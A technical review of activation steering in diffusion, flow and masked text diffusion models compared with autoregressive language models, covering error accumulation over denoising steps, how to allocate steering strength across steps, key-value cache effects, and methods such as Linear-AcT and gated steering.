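The strength tests don't show whether drift grows from step to step. Raising the strength makes each edit larger and also increases their sum, so damage would rise whether it came from the size of individual edits or from their accumulation. The step test in FLUX.1-schnell can't separate these two causes either, because the last two edits had no effect.

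In theory, the effect of steering could grow over the denoising steps, but existing results do not establish that it does. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses errors from compressed or cached networks with a recursion like the one for steering. If the largest factor by which a step can stretch an error stays above 1 over many steps, errors can grow exponentially, though an error in a direction that is stretched less may still shrink. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) derives conditions under which each step passes on at least all of the incoming error. One is the strong assumption that the network's output follows the same Gaussian distribution whatever its input. In November 2026, *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026) still described the basic sources of error amplification as poorly understood.

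The measured distance between generated and true distributions may rise during denoising without any new error. At high noise, the two distributions look alike because both are mostly noise, so removing the noise can reveal a difference that was already there. This complicates the interpretation of the 2023 study, which, according to *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026), found that the distance stayed stable early in a 1,000-step process and rose rapidly near the end.

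A better control changes the size of each edit while keeping the total push the same. With 40 equal Euler steps, four conditions are enough:

| Steered steps | Strength at each | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | α | S |
| Every second step | 2α | S |
| Every second step | α | S/2 |
| All 40 | 2α | 2S |

The first two conditions cover the same noise levels and apply the same total push. If they cause equal damage, the damage depends on the accumulated push. If the second causes clearly more damage, the individual edits are too large, and we would expect the second condition to resemble the fourth more than the first. The strengths should be high enough to cause visible damage in at least one condition, and all four conditions should use the same prompts and starting noise. The test needs a model with many steps, so that neighbouring steps respond similarly to the vector.

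If the first two conditions cause equal damage, the pushes might simply add up, or later steps might amplify them. To find out which, researchers could steer one step, run the rest without steering, and measure the distance between this latent and the unsteered one at each step, divided by the natural spread of latents in the same direction at that noise level. In the one-mode example, this ratio stays constant under an exact deterministic sampler, even when the distance shrinks tenfold or triples. A rising ratio would therefore indicate real growth, for example because the latent moves from one mode to another or because the network makes errors on a latent unlike those it was trained on.

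## Text diffusion models and dividing steering strength over steps

Text diffusion models generate text over repeated denoising steps, as image models do with images. In masked diffusion, the kind that researchers have steered most, the latent is a sequence of tokens, and every position starts as a blank called a mask. At each denoising step, the network takes the whole sequence as input and predicts a token for every masked position at once. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next step, until no masks remain. The share of positions still masked corresponds to the noise level, so early steps have many masks. In training, the network learns to restore tokens hidden at random in real text.

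The sampler chooses which predictions to fix and how many. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, call these choices the commitment order and the commitment budget. A common rule fixes a set number of the network's most confident predictions at each step. In the usual sampler, a fixed token never changes, but a sampler called ReMDM can mask it again and let the network revise it.

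### How a passing push becomes permanent

Suppose that at one masked position the network gives "dull" a probability of 55% and "good" 45%, and that the sampler always picks the more likely word. Steering that raises the log-odds of "good" by 0.1 doesn't change the word, because "dull" is still more likely. Steering that raises them by 0.3 lifts "good" to 52.5%, so the sampler picks it instead. If the sampler fixes the position at this step, "good" stays in the text even if steering stops immediately, and the network takes it as input at every later step. If the position stays masked, the network predicts it again at the next step, and the earlier steering has no lasting effect unless it changed a token elsewhere or the choice of which positions to fix.

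In the one-mode example with a continuous latent, later steps removed nine tenths of an early push by moving the same pixel back. In masked text, however, later steps can only choose the remaining words to fit the changed word.

Early steering can also have a large effect on a text while directly changing very few words. If the sampler fixes one token per step in a text of 60 tokens, steering at a single step can directly change at most one token. A token changed at the first step becomes context for the other 59, while one changed at the last step affects no others.

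### When topic, sentiment and style form

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when attributes appear during generation in four text diffusion models. They trained sparse autoencoders on hidden states taken at many masking rates, then looked for features that separate sports from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing.

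To get a commitment profile for each attribute, they generated 5,000 unsteered texts per model and kept those that a classifier confidently assigned to the attribute. They then divided the run into eight blocks and calculated each block's share of the total growth in the relevant features' average activation. The table gives results for the deepest layer they studied in each model.

| Model | Parameters | Steps | When the features grow |
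|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 1,024 | 71% of topic growth in the first eighth |
| SEDD | 124 million | 1,024 | 75% of topic growth in the first eighth |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 64 | About 72% of sentiment growth in the first eighth, topic and style more spread out |
| Dream | 7 billion | 256 | All growth in the last quarter, for every attribute |

In MDLM, topic reaches half of its growth at step 22, about 2% of the way through the run, and sentiment does so at step 232, about 23% of the way through. MDLM's texts have 1,024 tokens, so if the sampler fixes them at an even rate, only about 22 are in place when the topic is half formed. The topic can form this early because its features are also active at masked positions, and early in the run they are more active there than at positions that already have a token.

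Dream's late profile may come from its training. Its developers started from Qwen2.5, which writes one token at a time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream kept a tendency to settle content late.

These profiles measure when features grow in the hidden states, which isn't necessarily when steering works best. In image models, attributes were sometimes easy to detect at steps where editing them had no effect, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between layers. In MDLM, a classifier detected sentiment most accurately at layer 8, but steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, which has the same architecture and training data but a different training objective, later layers were better for both detecting and steering sentiment.

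### The best way to divide the strength

To work out where steering should go, Zhou and colleagues treat it as a budget problem. They measure cost with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability of a run with steering and its probability without. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total cost is a sum too:

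KL(steered run, unsteered run) = sum over steps of the average KL at step t

At each step the divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so for a small strength α_t it grows with the square of the strength, as ½·c_t·α_t². The shift towards the target attribute, called the gain, grows in proportion to the strength, as s_t·α_t. The problem is to choose the strengths that give the largest total gain for a given total divergence.

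Raising α_t slightly adds s_t to the gain and c_t·α_t to the cost, per unit of strength. If one step offers more gain per unit of cost than another, it pays to move some strength there. At the optimum the ratio is equal at all steps, so

α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t

The best schedule's gain, divided by the gain of a uniform schedule with the same cost, is the square root of

(sum of s_t²/c_t)·(sum of c_t) / (sum of s_t)²

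This example has ten steps with equal costs, c_t = 1, and gains that add up to 1. One strong step has 0.71 of the gain, and the other nine share the rest equally. All four schedules below have a total cost of 5.

| Schedule | Strength at the strong step | Strength at the other nine | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 each | 1.00 |
| Best | 3.13 | 0.14 each | 2.27 |
| Strong step only | 3.16 | 0 | 2.25 |
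| One wrong step only | 0 | 3.16 at one, 0 at the rest | 0.10 |

The best schedule shifts the attribute 2.27 times as far as the uniform one, or equally far at about a fifth of the cost. Nearly all of this advantage comes from concentrating on the strong step, since the small amounts of steering at other steps add little. A schedule that concentrates on the wrong step, as in the last row, shifts the attribute only a tenth as far as uniform steering would.

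The assumption that steering does equal damage at every step also matters. For a single choice between two words, where the target word has probability p and steering raises its log-odds, the gain in probability and the damage coefficient both equal p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Their ratio is always 1, so uniform steering is already optimal, because steering a settled choice has little effect but also does little damage. Concentrating the strength helps only where the gain falls faster than the damage, for example if a sports vector continues to disturb the wording of a text whose topic is already settled.

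Since s_t and c_t are hard to measure, Zhou and colleagues use the commitment profile instead. Their adaptive schedule gives each block strength in proportion to its share of feature growth, with full strength in the peak block. This is optimal if feature growth tracks the gain and the cost hardly varies, but they haven't verified either condition.

### Comparison with uniform and interval schedules

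They compared the adaptive schedule with uniform steering and with an interval schedule based on the guidance intervals used in image models. The interval schedule applies constant strength within the shortest run of blocks containing at least 80% of the feature growth. With each schedule, they added the directions of the same 20 features and tried strengths from 1 to 20.

The next table shows each schedule at the strength that gave the highest classifier confidence in the target attribute while keeping quality above a set limit. The figures are averages over sentiment, topic and style, steered one at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. Repetitive text from LLaDA gets misleadingly low perplexity, so for LLaDA the table instead gives fluency, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

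| Model and quality measure | No steering | Uniform | Interval | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, perplexity | 34.2%, 46.0 | 89.5%, 86.3 | 89.6%, 88.5 | 89.1%, 59.7 |
| SEDD, perplexity | 33.4%, 48.1 | 97.7%, 83.8 | 96.5%, 67.7 | 89.1%, 48.9 |
| Dream, perplexity | 30.8%, 8.6 | 99.5%, 35.8 | 99.2%, 26.7 | 98.8%, 20.8 |
| LLaDA, fluency | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 91.6%, 2.64 | 84.8%, 2.97 |

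On MDLM, the adaptive schedule reaches almost the same confidence as the other schedules with much less damage. On SEDD and LLaDA, it preserves quality better but steers less than uniform steering, by 9 and 10 percentage points. The range of strengths may explain some of that shortfall, because the adaptive schedule's best settings were often close to the upper limit of 20.

Classifiers can give unreadable text high confidence scores. One uniformly steered text from Dream began "a match in 3 final the all match good there time time", and the classifiers rated it as certainly positive and certainly about sports.

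Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedules at equal confidence. The adaptive schedule gave better quality than uniform steering in 82.2% of these comparisons and better quality than the interval schedule in 71.5%. But at equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons with uniform steering and 47.5% with the interval schedule. They conclude that the additional damage from uniform steering doesn't make control stronger.

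The two results are hard to reconcile with the theorem, which predicts an advantage for the adaptive schedule at both equal confidence and equal quality. If damage rose steadily with confidence under each schedule, better quality at equal confidence would imply higher confidence at equal quality. The results probably differ because quality doesn't change steadily with strength and because the two comparisons sample different parts of the range. The adaptive schedule's benefit is therefore less certain than it appears from the 82.2% figure.

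The theorem also predicts that attributes with more concentrated profiles benefit more. The order of the three attributes matched this prediction exactly in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, and partly in Dream. The probability of a match this good by chance is about 0.7%.

However, this test compares the schedules at the same α, where a concentrated schedule steers less in total. If one of eight blocks has 71% of the growth, the adaptive schedule applies only 18% of the total push of a uniform schedule. Less steering usually does less damage, so a concentrated schedule could look better even if it steered at the wrong time. Shuffling the same strengths among the blocks would control for this. If the original order still did better than the shuffled ones at equal confidence, timing would explain the difference.

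Steering several attributes at once also raises the question of how to divide strength among them, because the same strength moves some attributes further than others. In MDLM, uniform steering towards positive sentiment and formal style together reached only 32% confidence in positive sentiment. When Zhou and colleagues first scaled each attribute's strength by how hard it was to steer alone, confidence reached 78%, though perplexity rose from 85 to 98. Steering also changed attributes it was meant to leave alone. The largest such change on MDLM was 57 percentage points with uniform steering and 33 with the adaptive schedule, but on the other models the adaptive schedule's advantage was smaller or reversed.

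### Where the cost formula stops working

The derivation treats the gain and cost at each step as independent of earlier steering. This is reasonable for very small pushes, but the pushes in the experiments are large enough to raise average confidence from about a third to nine tenths. If steering at the first few steps has already made a text about sports, later steps have little left to gain, regardless of the unsteered profile. A token fixed early can also make a later push more effective by making related words more likely.

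The KL divergence reflects intended changes as well as unintended ones. If one in five unsteered texts is about sports, making all of them about sports gives a divergence of at least ln 5, or about 1.6, even if every text is perfectly written. A schedule that minimises the divergence therefore doesn't necessarily give the most fluent text.

The sum doesn't work for deterministic samplers. A sampler that always takes the likeliest token gives one outcome probability 1 and all others 0. At each step, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions is then zero if steering changes no token and infinite if it changes one, so there is no smooth coefficient c_t to divide by. The four models in these experiments avoid this problem because they sample tokens from the predicted probabilities. Aigueperse and colleagues mostly generate text deterministically, so the formula wouldn't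 apply to those runs.

Image samplers have the same limitation. If a sampler adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² at a step, a push that moves the next latent by a distance m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) between the steered and unsteered distributions at that step. This divergence grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and ordinary DDIM and Euler sampling use σ = 0. Applying the allocation rule to these samplers requires another measure of how much steering changes the output, such as the distance between finished images.

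### Steering every position or only the masked ones

A steering vector can act at every position or only at masked ones. Steering a position whose token is already fixed can't change that token, but it can still affect the masked positions that attend to it. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered sparse autoencoder features at each of 30 denoising steps, at all positions in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA.

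Each edit's score was the amount it strengthened the concept plus 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity. The best score was 0.38 on Dream, at the deepest layer tested, and 0.20 on LLaDA, at the second deepest. Since the two models also differ in architecture and training, these scores don't show which positions are better to steer. The amount of steering differs too. If the sampler fixes tokens at an even rate over 30 steps, about 52% of positions are masked on average, so steering every position adds the vector nearly twice as often as steering only the masked ones.

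Hidden states at a position keep changing after its token is fixed. Wang and colleagues tracked the most active features while Dream solved school mathematics problems, fixing one token per step. Features in deep layers kept changing at positions whose tokens were already fixed, especially when the sampler fixed confident predictions first. The order also affected accuracy, which was 8% when the sampler fixed tokens in random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders based on confidence.

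### Hidden states that encode progress

LLaDA and Dream receive no explicit signal for the noise level, but their hidden states contain information about it. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that take the hidden state at a single position and estimate the share of tokens already fixed. In LLaDA, the estimates explained more than half of the variance in that share at every layer, for both masked and fixed positions.

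To shift this signal, they averaged the hidden states at each of 100 levels of progress, then subtracted the average for the current level and added the average for another. In a late layer, shifting the signal towards the end of the run made the predictions more confident, and shifting it towards the start made them less confident. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions only about half as much.

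A steering vector meant for sentiment or topic could have this effect by accident if it overlaps with the progress signal. It would speed up or slow down the run in a sampler that fixes every prediction above some level of confidence. A sampler that fixes a set number of predictions per step is less affected, because only the ranking of positions matters. Building the vector from two sets of texts with equal masking rates, as Zhou and colleagues do, should remove most of the overlap.

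The network can also counteract steering within a single step. When Rulli and colleagues shifted the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA, later layers brought the estimate of progress almost back to its original value, except when the shift was extreme. This may be one reason *DLM-Scope* had its best results in deep layers, although the middle layers worked best for sentiment in MDLM.

### Steering by choosing which tokens to fix

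Aigueperse and colleagues propose steering the sampler's choices instead of the predictions. At each step they fill all the masks with the network's current predictions and score the complete text for a target such as negative sentiment. They then delete each provisional token in turn and measure how far the score falls. The sampler ranks positions by

λ·(confidence) + (1 − λ)·(contribution to the target)

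with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.75, a token with confidence 0.9 and contribution 0.1 scores 0.70, while one with confidence 0.8 and contribution 0.8 scores 0.80. The sampler fixes the second token first, so it becomes context for the rest of the text.

As λ fell from 1 to 0.5, the target score and perplexity both rose in every tested setting. This happened with a mean-difference steering vector, with another steering method that reshapes the distribution of activations, and with no activation steering at all. The last case shows that committing to less confident predictions early can make text less fluent even when steering hasn't pushed the hidden states outside their usual range.

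The method can only select from what the network already predicts, but it works for goals with no single steering direction, such as making a summary agree with its dialogue. The scorer also has to rate many versions of the text, each with one token deleted. A 60-token text with one token fixed per step requires 1,830 of these ratings, although the scorer can process all the versions for one step together.

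A second method keeps the ordinary ranking by confidence but varies how many tokens it fixes at each step, from one to three, depending on how confident the network is and how well the provisional text matches the target. Aigueperse and colleagues compared it with a schedule that picks the number at random and takes the same number of steps on average. They describe their results as competitive with that baseline but do not claim to beat it.

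### Setting direction and strength from the previous step

The provisional text can also determine the steering vector. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reduce false statements by LLaDA and Dream. After each step, the method passes the complete provisional answer through the first part of the model and stores the resulting hidden states. At the next step, a small trained network combines these with the current hidden states to produce a separate steering vector for each position. Another small network sets the strength from the step number and the average uncertainty of the previous predictions at masked positions.

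They train both networks to predict the tokens of factually correct answers, penalize large vectors, and leave the language model's weights unchanged. The first step has no steering because no earlier prediction exists. Any false token that the sampler finalizes at that step stays in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' method raised LLaDA's accuracy from 22.1% to 43.4% on one multiple-choice measure of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A fixed mean-difference vector reached 23.8%, and giving the model a few example answers reached 30.3%. When the model wrote its own answers, the method raised the share rated true from 49.2% to 57.4%, compared with 50.0% for the fixed vector. The large advantage over the fixed vector reflects both the method's use of feedback and its direct training on correct answers.

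### Fixed schedules compared with feedback

A fixed schedule such as the adaptive one is based on average behaviour over many runs. It takes little compute once someone has measured the profile, and 25 to 500 suitable texts are usually enough to measure it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, steering with sparse autoencoders increased generation time by 5% to 51%, while adding a plain vector took almost no extra time. But a fixed schedule steers every text the same way, including texts that would have had the attribute anyway.

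The allocation theorem applies to dividing strength among texts as well as steps, so it also gives an estimate of how much feedback could help. Suppose a share q of texts still needs steering, the rest would gain nothing, and a given steering strength carries the same penalty in every text. Steering only the texts that need it then produces 1/√q times the total shift of a fixed schedule at the same average penalty. Unsteered LLaDA already averaged 69% confidence in positive sentiment on its test prompts. If that means about 31% of texts need steering, perfect feedback would improve on the fixed schedule by a factor of 1.8. For an attribute that hardly any texts have without steering, the factor is close to 1.

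Real feedback will achieve less, because the signal can be wrong. *TRACESTEER* uses uncertainty to set the steering strength, but a model can be confident about something false. Feedback also arrives late when an attribute forms at the start, and in masked text diffusion the sampler can't change the tokens it has already fixed by then. In an image model, a late correction can still act on the whole latent, so a gate that reads the current hidden states, like the classifier in SHIFT, has more chances to correct a mistake.

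The two approaches could work together, with a fixed schedule for the first steps and feedback afterwards. Researchers could test this by steering LLaDA with the same set of features under three conditions: the fixed schedule alone, feedback alone, and the combination. They would need to compare fluency at equal confidence and count the extra network evaluations. They should also test one attribute that is common in unsteered texts and one that is rare, since feedback should help much more with the common one.

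## How this differs from steering autoregressive language models

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time and never changes a token it has written. Steering acts many times in such a model, as it does in a diffusion model, because an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the network and the usual method adds the steering vector in every pass. The language model also stores the attention keys and values for every token and layer in a key-value cache, so that later tokens can use them without recomputation. Most image models discard them after each step. If a hidden state was steered, the keys and values computed from it stay altered for as long as the token remains in the context.

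### What builds up in the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that steering at every token compounds both upwards through the layers and forwards into later tokens, until the model is oversteered. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure it, and the structure of the network limits how far it can be true.

In an autoregressive language model, steering the output of layer 20 changes the cached keys and values only from layer 21 upwards. As long as the generated text stays the same, layer 20 therefore receives the same input as it would without steering, and the vector is added there only once per token, however many earlier tokens were steered. In a diffusion model, the altered latent is fed into the first layer at the next step, so the input to the steered layer changes from the second step on.

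Attention also averages over the cache rather than summing it. Suppose steering shifts the value of every steered token by δ and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A later token's attention output then shifts by s·δ, where s is the share of attention on steered tokens and can't exceed 1. If each layer's attention added a tenth of the average shift in the tokens it reads, the twelve layers above the steered one could multiply the shift by at most 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1, regardless of the text's length.

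Growth up to that limit may still do harm. At the start of a conversation, the context is mostly unsteered prompt and s is small. After several steered replies, s may be close to 1, so the same steering strength produces a larger total push. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) cites earlier work in which editing the state at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. The rise in s could explain this, but so could the text itself, since each odd sentence becomes context for the next.

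Vitenko's own method edits far fewer tokens. It shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to discourage the model from rechecking its work. The edit is strong, since the vector has the same norm as the hidden state it is added to. To measure the effect of the cache, Vitenko ran the same 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. Tokens directly after an edited break, about 1% of the total, had a median probability 793 times higher with the edits. The edits could reach the other tokens only through the cache. For those, the median ratio of the probabilities with and without the edits was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. With so few edited tokens, s is normally tiny. The result doesn't show what happens when every token is steered.

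It also averages over tokens that would not be expected to depend much on the edited ones. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked a question whose answer should depend on the edited tokens. They had models write short passages about two meaningless "zones", and steered them towards positive or negative feeling during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

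Part of this effect came through the text, since the choice still shifted when Berg and Kaiser reprocessed the same transcript without steering, which gives a clean cache. To isolate the rest of the effect, they had the model write all the passages unsteered and applied steering only while building the cache. The text was then the same in every condition, but the choice still moved with the steering strength in five of the seven models. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. So cached edits can substantially affect a later token that depends on the passage containing them. Berg and Kaiser also found that, at a fixed total strength, one concentrated exposure tended to have a larger effect than several weaker ones, which a plain sum of edits would not predict.

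### How little steering a language model needs

If written tokens and the cache preserve the effect of early steering, the model may only need steering near the start of generation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, in four models. The five tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting answers to mathematics problems. These short interventions often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and they reduced scores on general tests by less. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without further steering.

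One strong edit can partly replace many weak ones. Within a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu show that adding a vector at strength λ to many tokens has approximately the same effect as adding it to one token at strength

β = λ · (attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

With 128 steered tokens at λ = 0.1 and equal attention on each, β is 12.8. Of the strengths tested, the one from this formula matched full steering most closely. It may not produce the best behaviour, because matching full steering may also reproduce the damage it does.

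Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through the cache or the written text. For a refusal, the first word could well be enough to sustain it. The text is a less obvious explanation for the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning. Berg and Kaiser's control would settle the question by keeping the opening that the model wrote under steering, recomputing the cache without steering, and letting the model continue.

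Belitsky and colleagues avoid repeated edits. They process the prompt normally, add one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value of its last token at every layer, and then generate without further edits. When used to encourage step-by-step reasoning, this method gave higher accuracy than ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It also took about 10 milliseconds per token instead of 15. The comparison is weak evidence that compounding was the problem with ordinary steering, because the two methods also use different vectors and change different layers.

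### The two loops side by side

| | Autoregressive language model | Diffusion or flow model |
|---|---|---|
| What one pass hands to the next | The written tokens and the key-value cache | The latent |
| A small change in one pass | Usually leaves the chosen token as it was, occasionally replaces it | Moves the latent a little, and later steps shrink or enlarge the difference |
| Earlier output | Fixed | Open to revision at every step |
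| What the network knows about its progress | The position of each token, not how much text is still to come | The noise level, in most models |
| Reach of an edit within one pass | The token being written | Every position of the sample |
| Guidance | Not part of ordinary decoding | Common, and it rescales the edit |

Masked text diffusion usually can't revise a token once it is fixed, as in autoregressive generation, but it processes all positions together, as other diffusion models do. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the effect of steering such models may depend on both the token position and the denoising step.

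Following one small edit through two passes illustrates the second row. Suppose a language model is about to write "warm" or "cold", each with probability 50%, and steering raises the log-odds of "warm" by 0.1. The probability of "warm" becomes 52.5%. If the steered and unsteered runs use the same random draw, they choose different words in one case out of 40. In the other 39, the text is identical and the edit remains only as one altered entry in the cache. If an attention head in the second pass gives that token 5% of its attention, the head's output receives 5% of the shift in the token's value vector. In the fortieth case, the second pass starts from a different word, and the two texts may have little in common from there on. If "warm" had started at 99%, the same edit would have changed the word in only about one case in a thousand.

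In the one-mode example of a diffusion model, with data of width 0.1 and four Euler steps, if an edit in the first step displaces the latent by 0.1, the second step shrinks that displacement to 0.067. If steering is still on and pushes equally hard, it adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.167. The edit displaces the latent in every run, and in this example halving the edit would halve the displacement.

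Each text either changes or doesn't, but over many texts the share with "warm" rises smoothly with steering strength, much as an image attribute might. Averages therefore hide the difference between steering text and steering images. Because a single text may not change at all, we learn more about a weak edit from a pair of images with the same starting noise than from a pair of texts. With texts, we need many samples or have to compare the probabilities themselves, as Vitenko did.

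In a flow model, the total push hardly depends on the number of steps, whereas a language model that writes twice as much text receives twice as many full-strength edits. A language model's schedule also has no equivalent of the noise level to mark the stage of generation, because token 300 may be near the end of one answer and near the start of another. Vitenko uses paragraph breaks to time the edits instead. Starting them after 0, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens made little difference on a development set, where the savings ranged from 44% to 52% of the tokens.

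### Linear-AcT on text and on images

Few methods have been used on both kinds of model. The most informative is Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Linear-AcT shifts activations and changes their spread so that those for one kind of input (the source) are distributed like those for another (the target), whereas a steering vector only shifts every activation by the same amount.

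It treats each component of the hidden state separately. Take its values for a set of source examples and for a set of target examples, sort both lists, and pair smallest with smallest, next with next, and so on. Then fit the straight line T(a) = ω·a + b that best maps one list to the other. With source values −2, 0 and 2 and target values 2, 3 and 4, the line is T(a) = 0.5·a + 3, which reproduces the target exactly. Adding the difference of the averages, 3, would give 1, 3 and 5, and two of these lie outside the target's range. The user sets a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

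(1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

At λ = 0.5 the value 2 becomes 3, halfway to its destination.

Since edits to one layer alter the next, Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the maps for earlier layers already switched on. This accounts for accumulation over layers, but the procedure does nothing similar for accumulation over denoising steps, and λ = 1 doesn't rule it out. If earlier steps had already brought an activation to the target average of 3, the map would move it to 4.5, and a constant shift would move it to 6. When removing a concept, however, the method leaves unchanged any value outside the range seen in the source examples. Here that range is −2 to 2, so an activation of 3 would stay at 3.

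Rodríguez and colleagues tested the language models Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with prompts known to elicit toxic replies. At λ = 1, the share of replies that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. Changing the spread of activations as well as their averages had no clear benefit over shifting only the averages, but it did matter when they added a topic such as football. Linear-AcT, which does both, worked best at about λ = 1, whereas shifting only the averages needed about λ = 2.5.

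For images, they used FLUX.1-schnell and a distilled SDXL, each with four denoising steps. They fitted the maps on 2,048 captions with and without a list of style terms, and tested them on 512 others. With SDXL at λ = 1, the share of images that CLIP assigned to the intended style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method also removed objects, such as a pink elephant, that the models tend to draw when a prompt says they are absent, though it failed on some prompts with FLUX.1-schnell.

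The next table gives the strength that worked best for each task. ITI is an older method that adds a vector found by a linear classifier, and Rodríguez and colleagues adapted it to images.

| Task and model | Linear-AcT | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text, Gemma2-2B | 1 | 8 |
| Less toxic text, Llama3-8B | 1 | 3 |
| Adding a topic to text, Gemma2-2B | about 1 | about 5 |
| Image style, SDXL | 1 | 2 |
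| Image style, FLUX.1-schnell | 1 | 1 |
| Removing an object, SDXL | 1 | 4 |
| Removing an object, FLUX.1-schnell | 1 | 5 |

A strength defined by the distance to a target distribution thus keeps its meaning across models, tasks, and both the autoregressive and denoising loops, while a steering vector's multiplier has to be tuned again each time. This is weak evidence about accumulation, though, because errors have few chances to add up over four denoising steps. A better test would be to fit the maps once on ordinary SDXL, run the model with 10, 25 and 50 steps, and check whether the best λ stays at 1.

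The effect sizes can't be used to compare the loops either. The drop in toxicity from 4.17% to 0.56% and the rise in style from 12% to 95% come from experiments with different goals, starting rates, classifiers and steered layers. Side effects are also measured differently, with perplexity and MMLU for text and similarity to a prompt for images. One common scale would be the steering effect as a share of the effect of an explicit instruction in the prompt, measured for the same concept, such as "football", in text and in images.

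### Steering only where it is needed

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing steering methods. For each layer they train a small classifier to tell unwanted examples, such as toxic sentences, from neutral ones. Its output h is a probability between 0 and 1, computed afresh for each token or image position, and it sets how much of the steering to apply:

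new state = (1 − h)·(original state) + h·(steered state)

Training uses only 32 unwanted, 32 desired and 32 neutral examples. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies with and without the gate. Each strength was set to minimise toxicity while letting perplexity rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fall by at most 3%. *LinEAS* (2025), a successor to Linear-AcT, trains the maps for all layers together.

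| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate lowers toxicity in every pair. With LinEAS on Gemma 2, however, perplexity also rose from 14.8 to 15.5, so some of the improvement came from using more of the permitted increase in perplexity. The mean-difference result on the same model is clearer evidence that the gate helps, because toxicity and perplexity both fell.

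For images, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried to blur a picture only if it contained a chosen object, such as a banana. Without the gate, steering blurred everything. With it, pictures without the object stayed mostly sharp, but in pictures with the object, the blur usually spread beyond it. Both these experiments and the image tests of LinEAS used DMD2, a distilled model that generates an image in one step. With only one step, no edit can affect a later one, so the experiments show that gating works inside an image network but not how it behaves in a sampling loop.

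The gate might reduce its own steering over many denoising steps. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that if earlier layers have already moved a state away from the unwanted examples, the gate's value h is lower and the next layer steers less. The same could happen from one denoising step to the next, as the object fades from the latent. But the gate's classifiers would need training at several noise levels, which a language model doesn't require.

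### Which lessons carry over

Steering directions computed from contrasting examples work in both kinds of model, and in both, steering too strongly lowers quality. When Rodríguez and colleagues pushed Linear-AcT beyond λ = 1 on text, perplexity rose quickly and the topic they were adding became less common. Excessive steering similarly spoils an image before it adds any more of the style. Both kinds of model also require a search for a good layer to steer, but the best choice differs between models. For toxicity, the best results came from steering normalisation layers in Gemma2-2B and attention outputs in Llama3-8B. In FLUX.1-schnell, steering the blocks nearest the output tended to degrade the picture, so Rodríguez and colleagues did not steer them.

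Findings about when to steer are much harder to transfer between the two kinds of model. For example, a layout edit that works in the first 20 of 50 denoising steps gives no reason to steer the first 40% of an essay. Steering only the first token of a reply, or only the first denoising step, may be enough, but for different reasons. An early edit to a language model's output lasts because nothing revises the token it produced, whereas a diffusion model revises the sample at every later step. Whether the edit survives those revisions depends on the attribute and on how near the sample is to a critical window.

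Ordinary language model decoding also has only one pass, so experience with it doesn't help in deciding how to divide an edit between the conditional and unconditional passes of a diffusion or flow model. Anyone adapting a method from text has to make that choice, and a wrong choice can reverse the edit.
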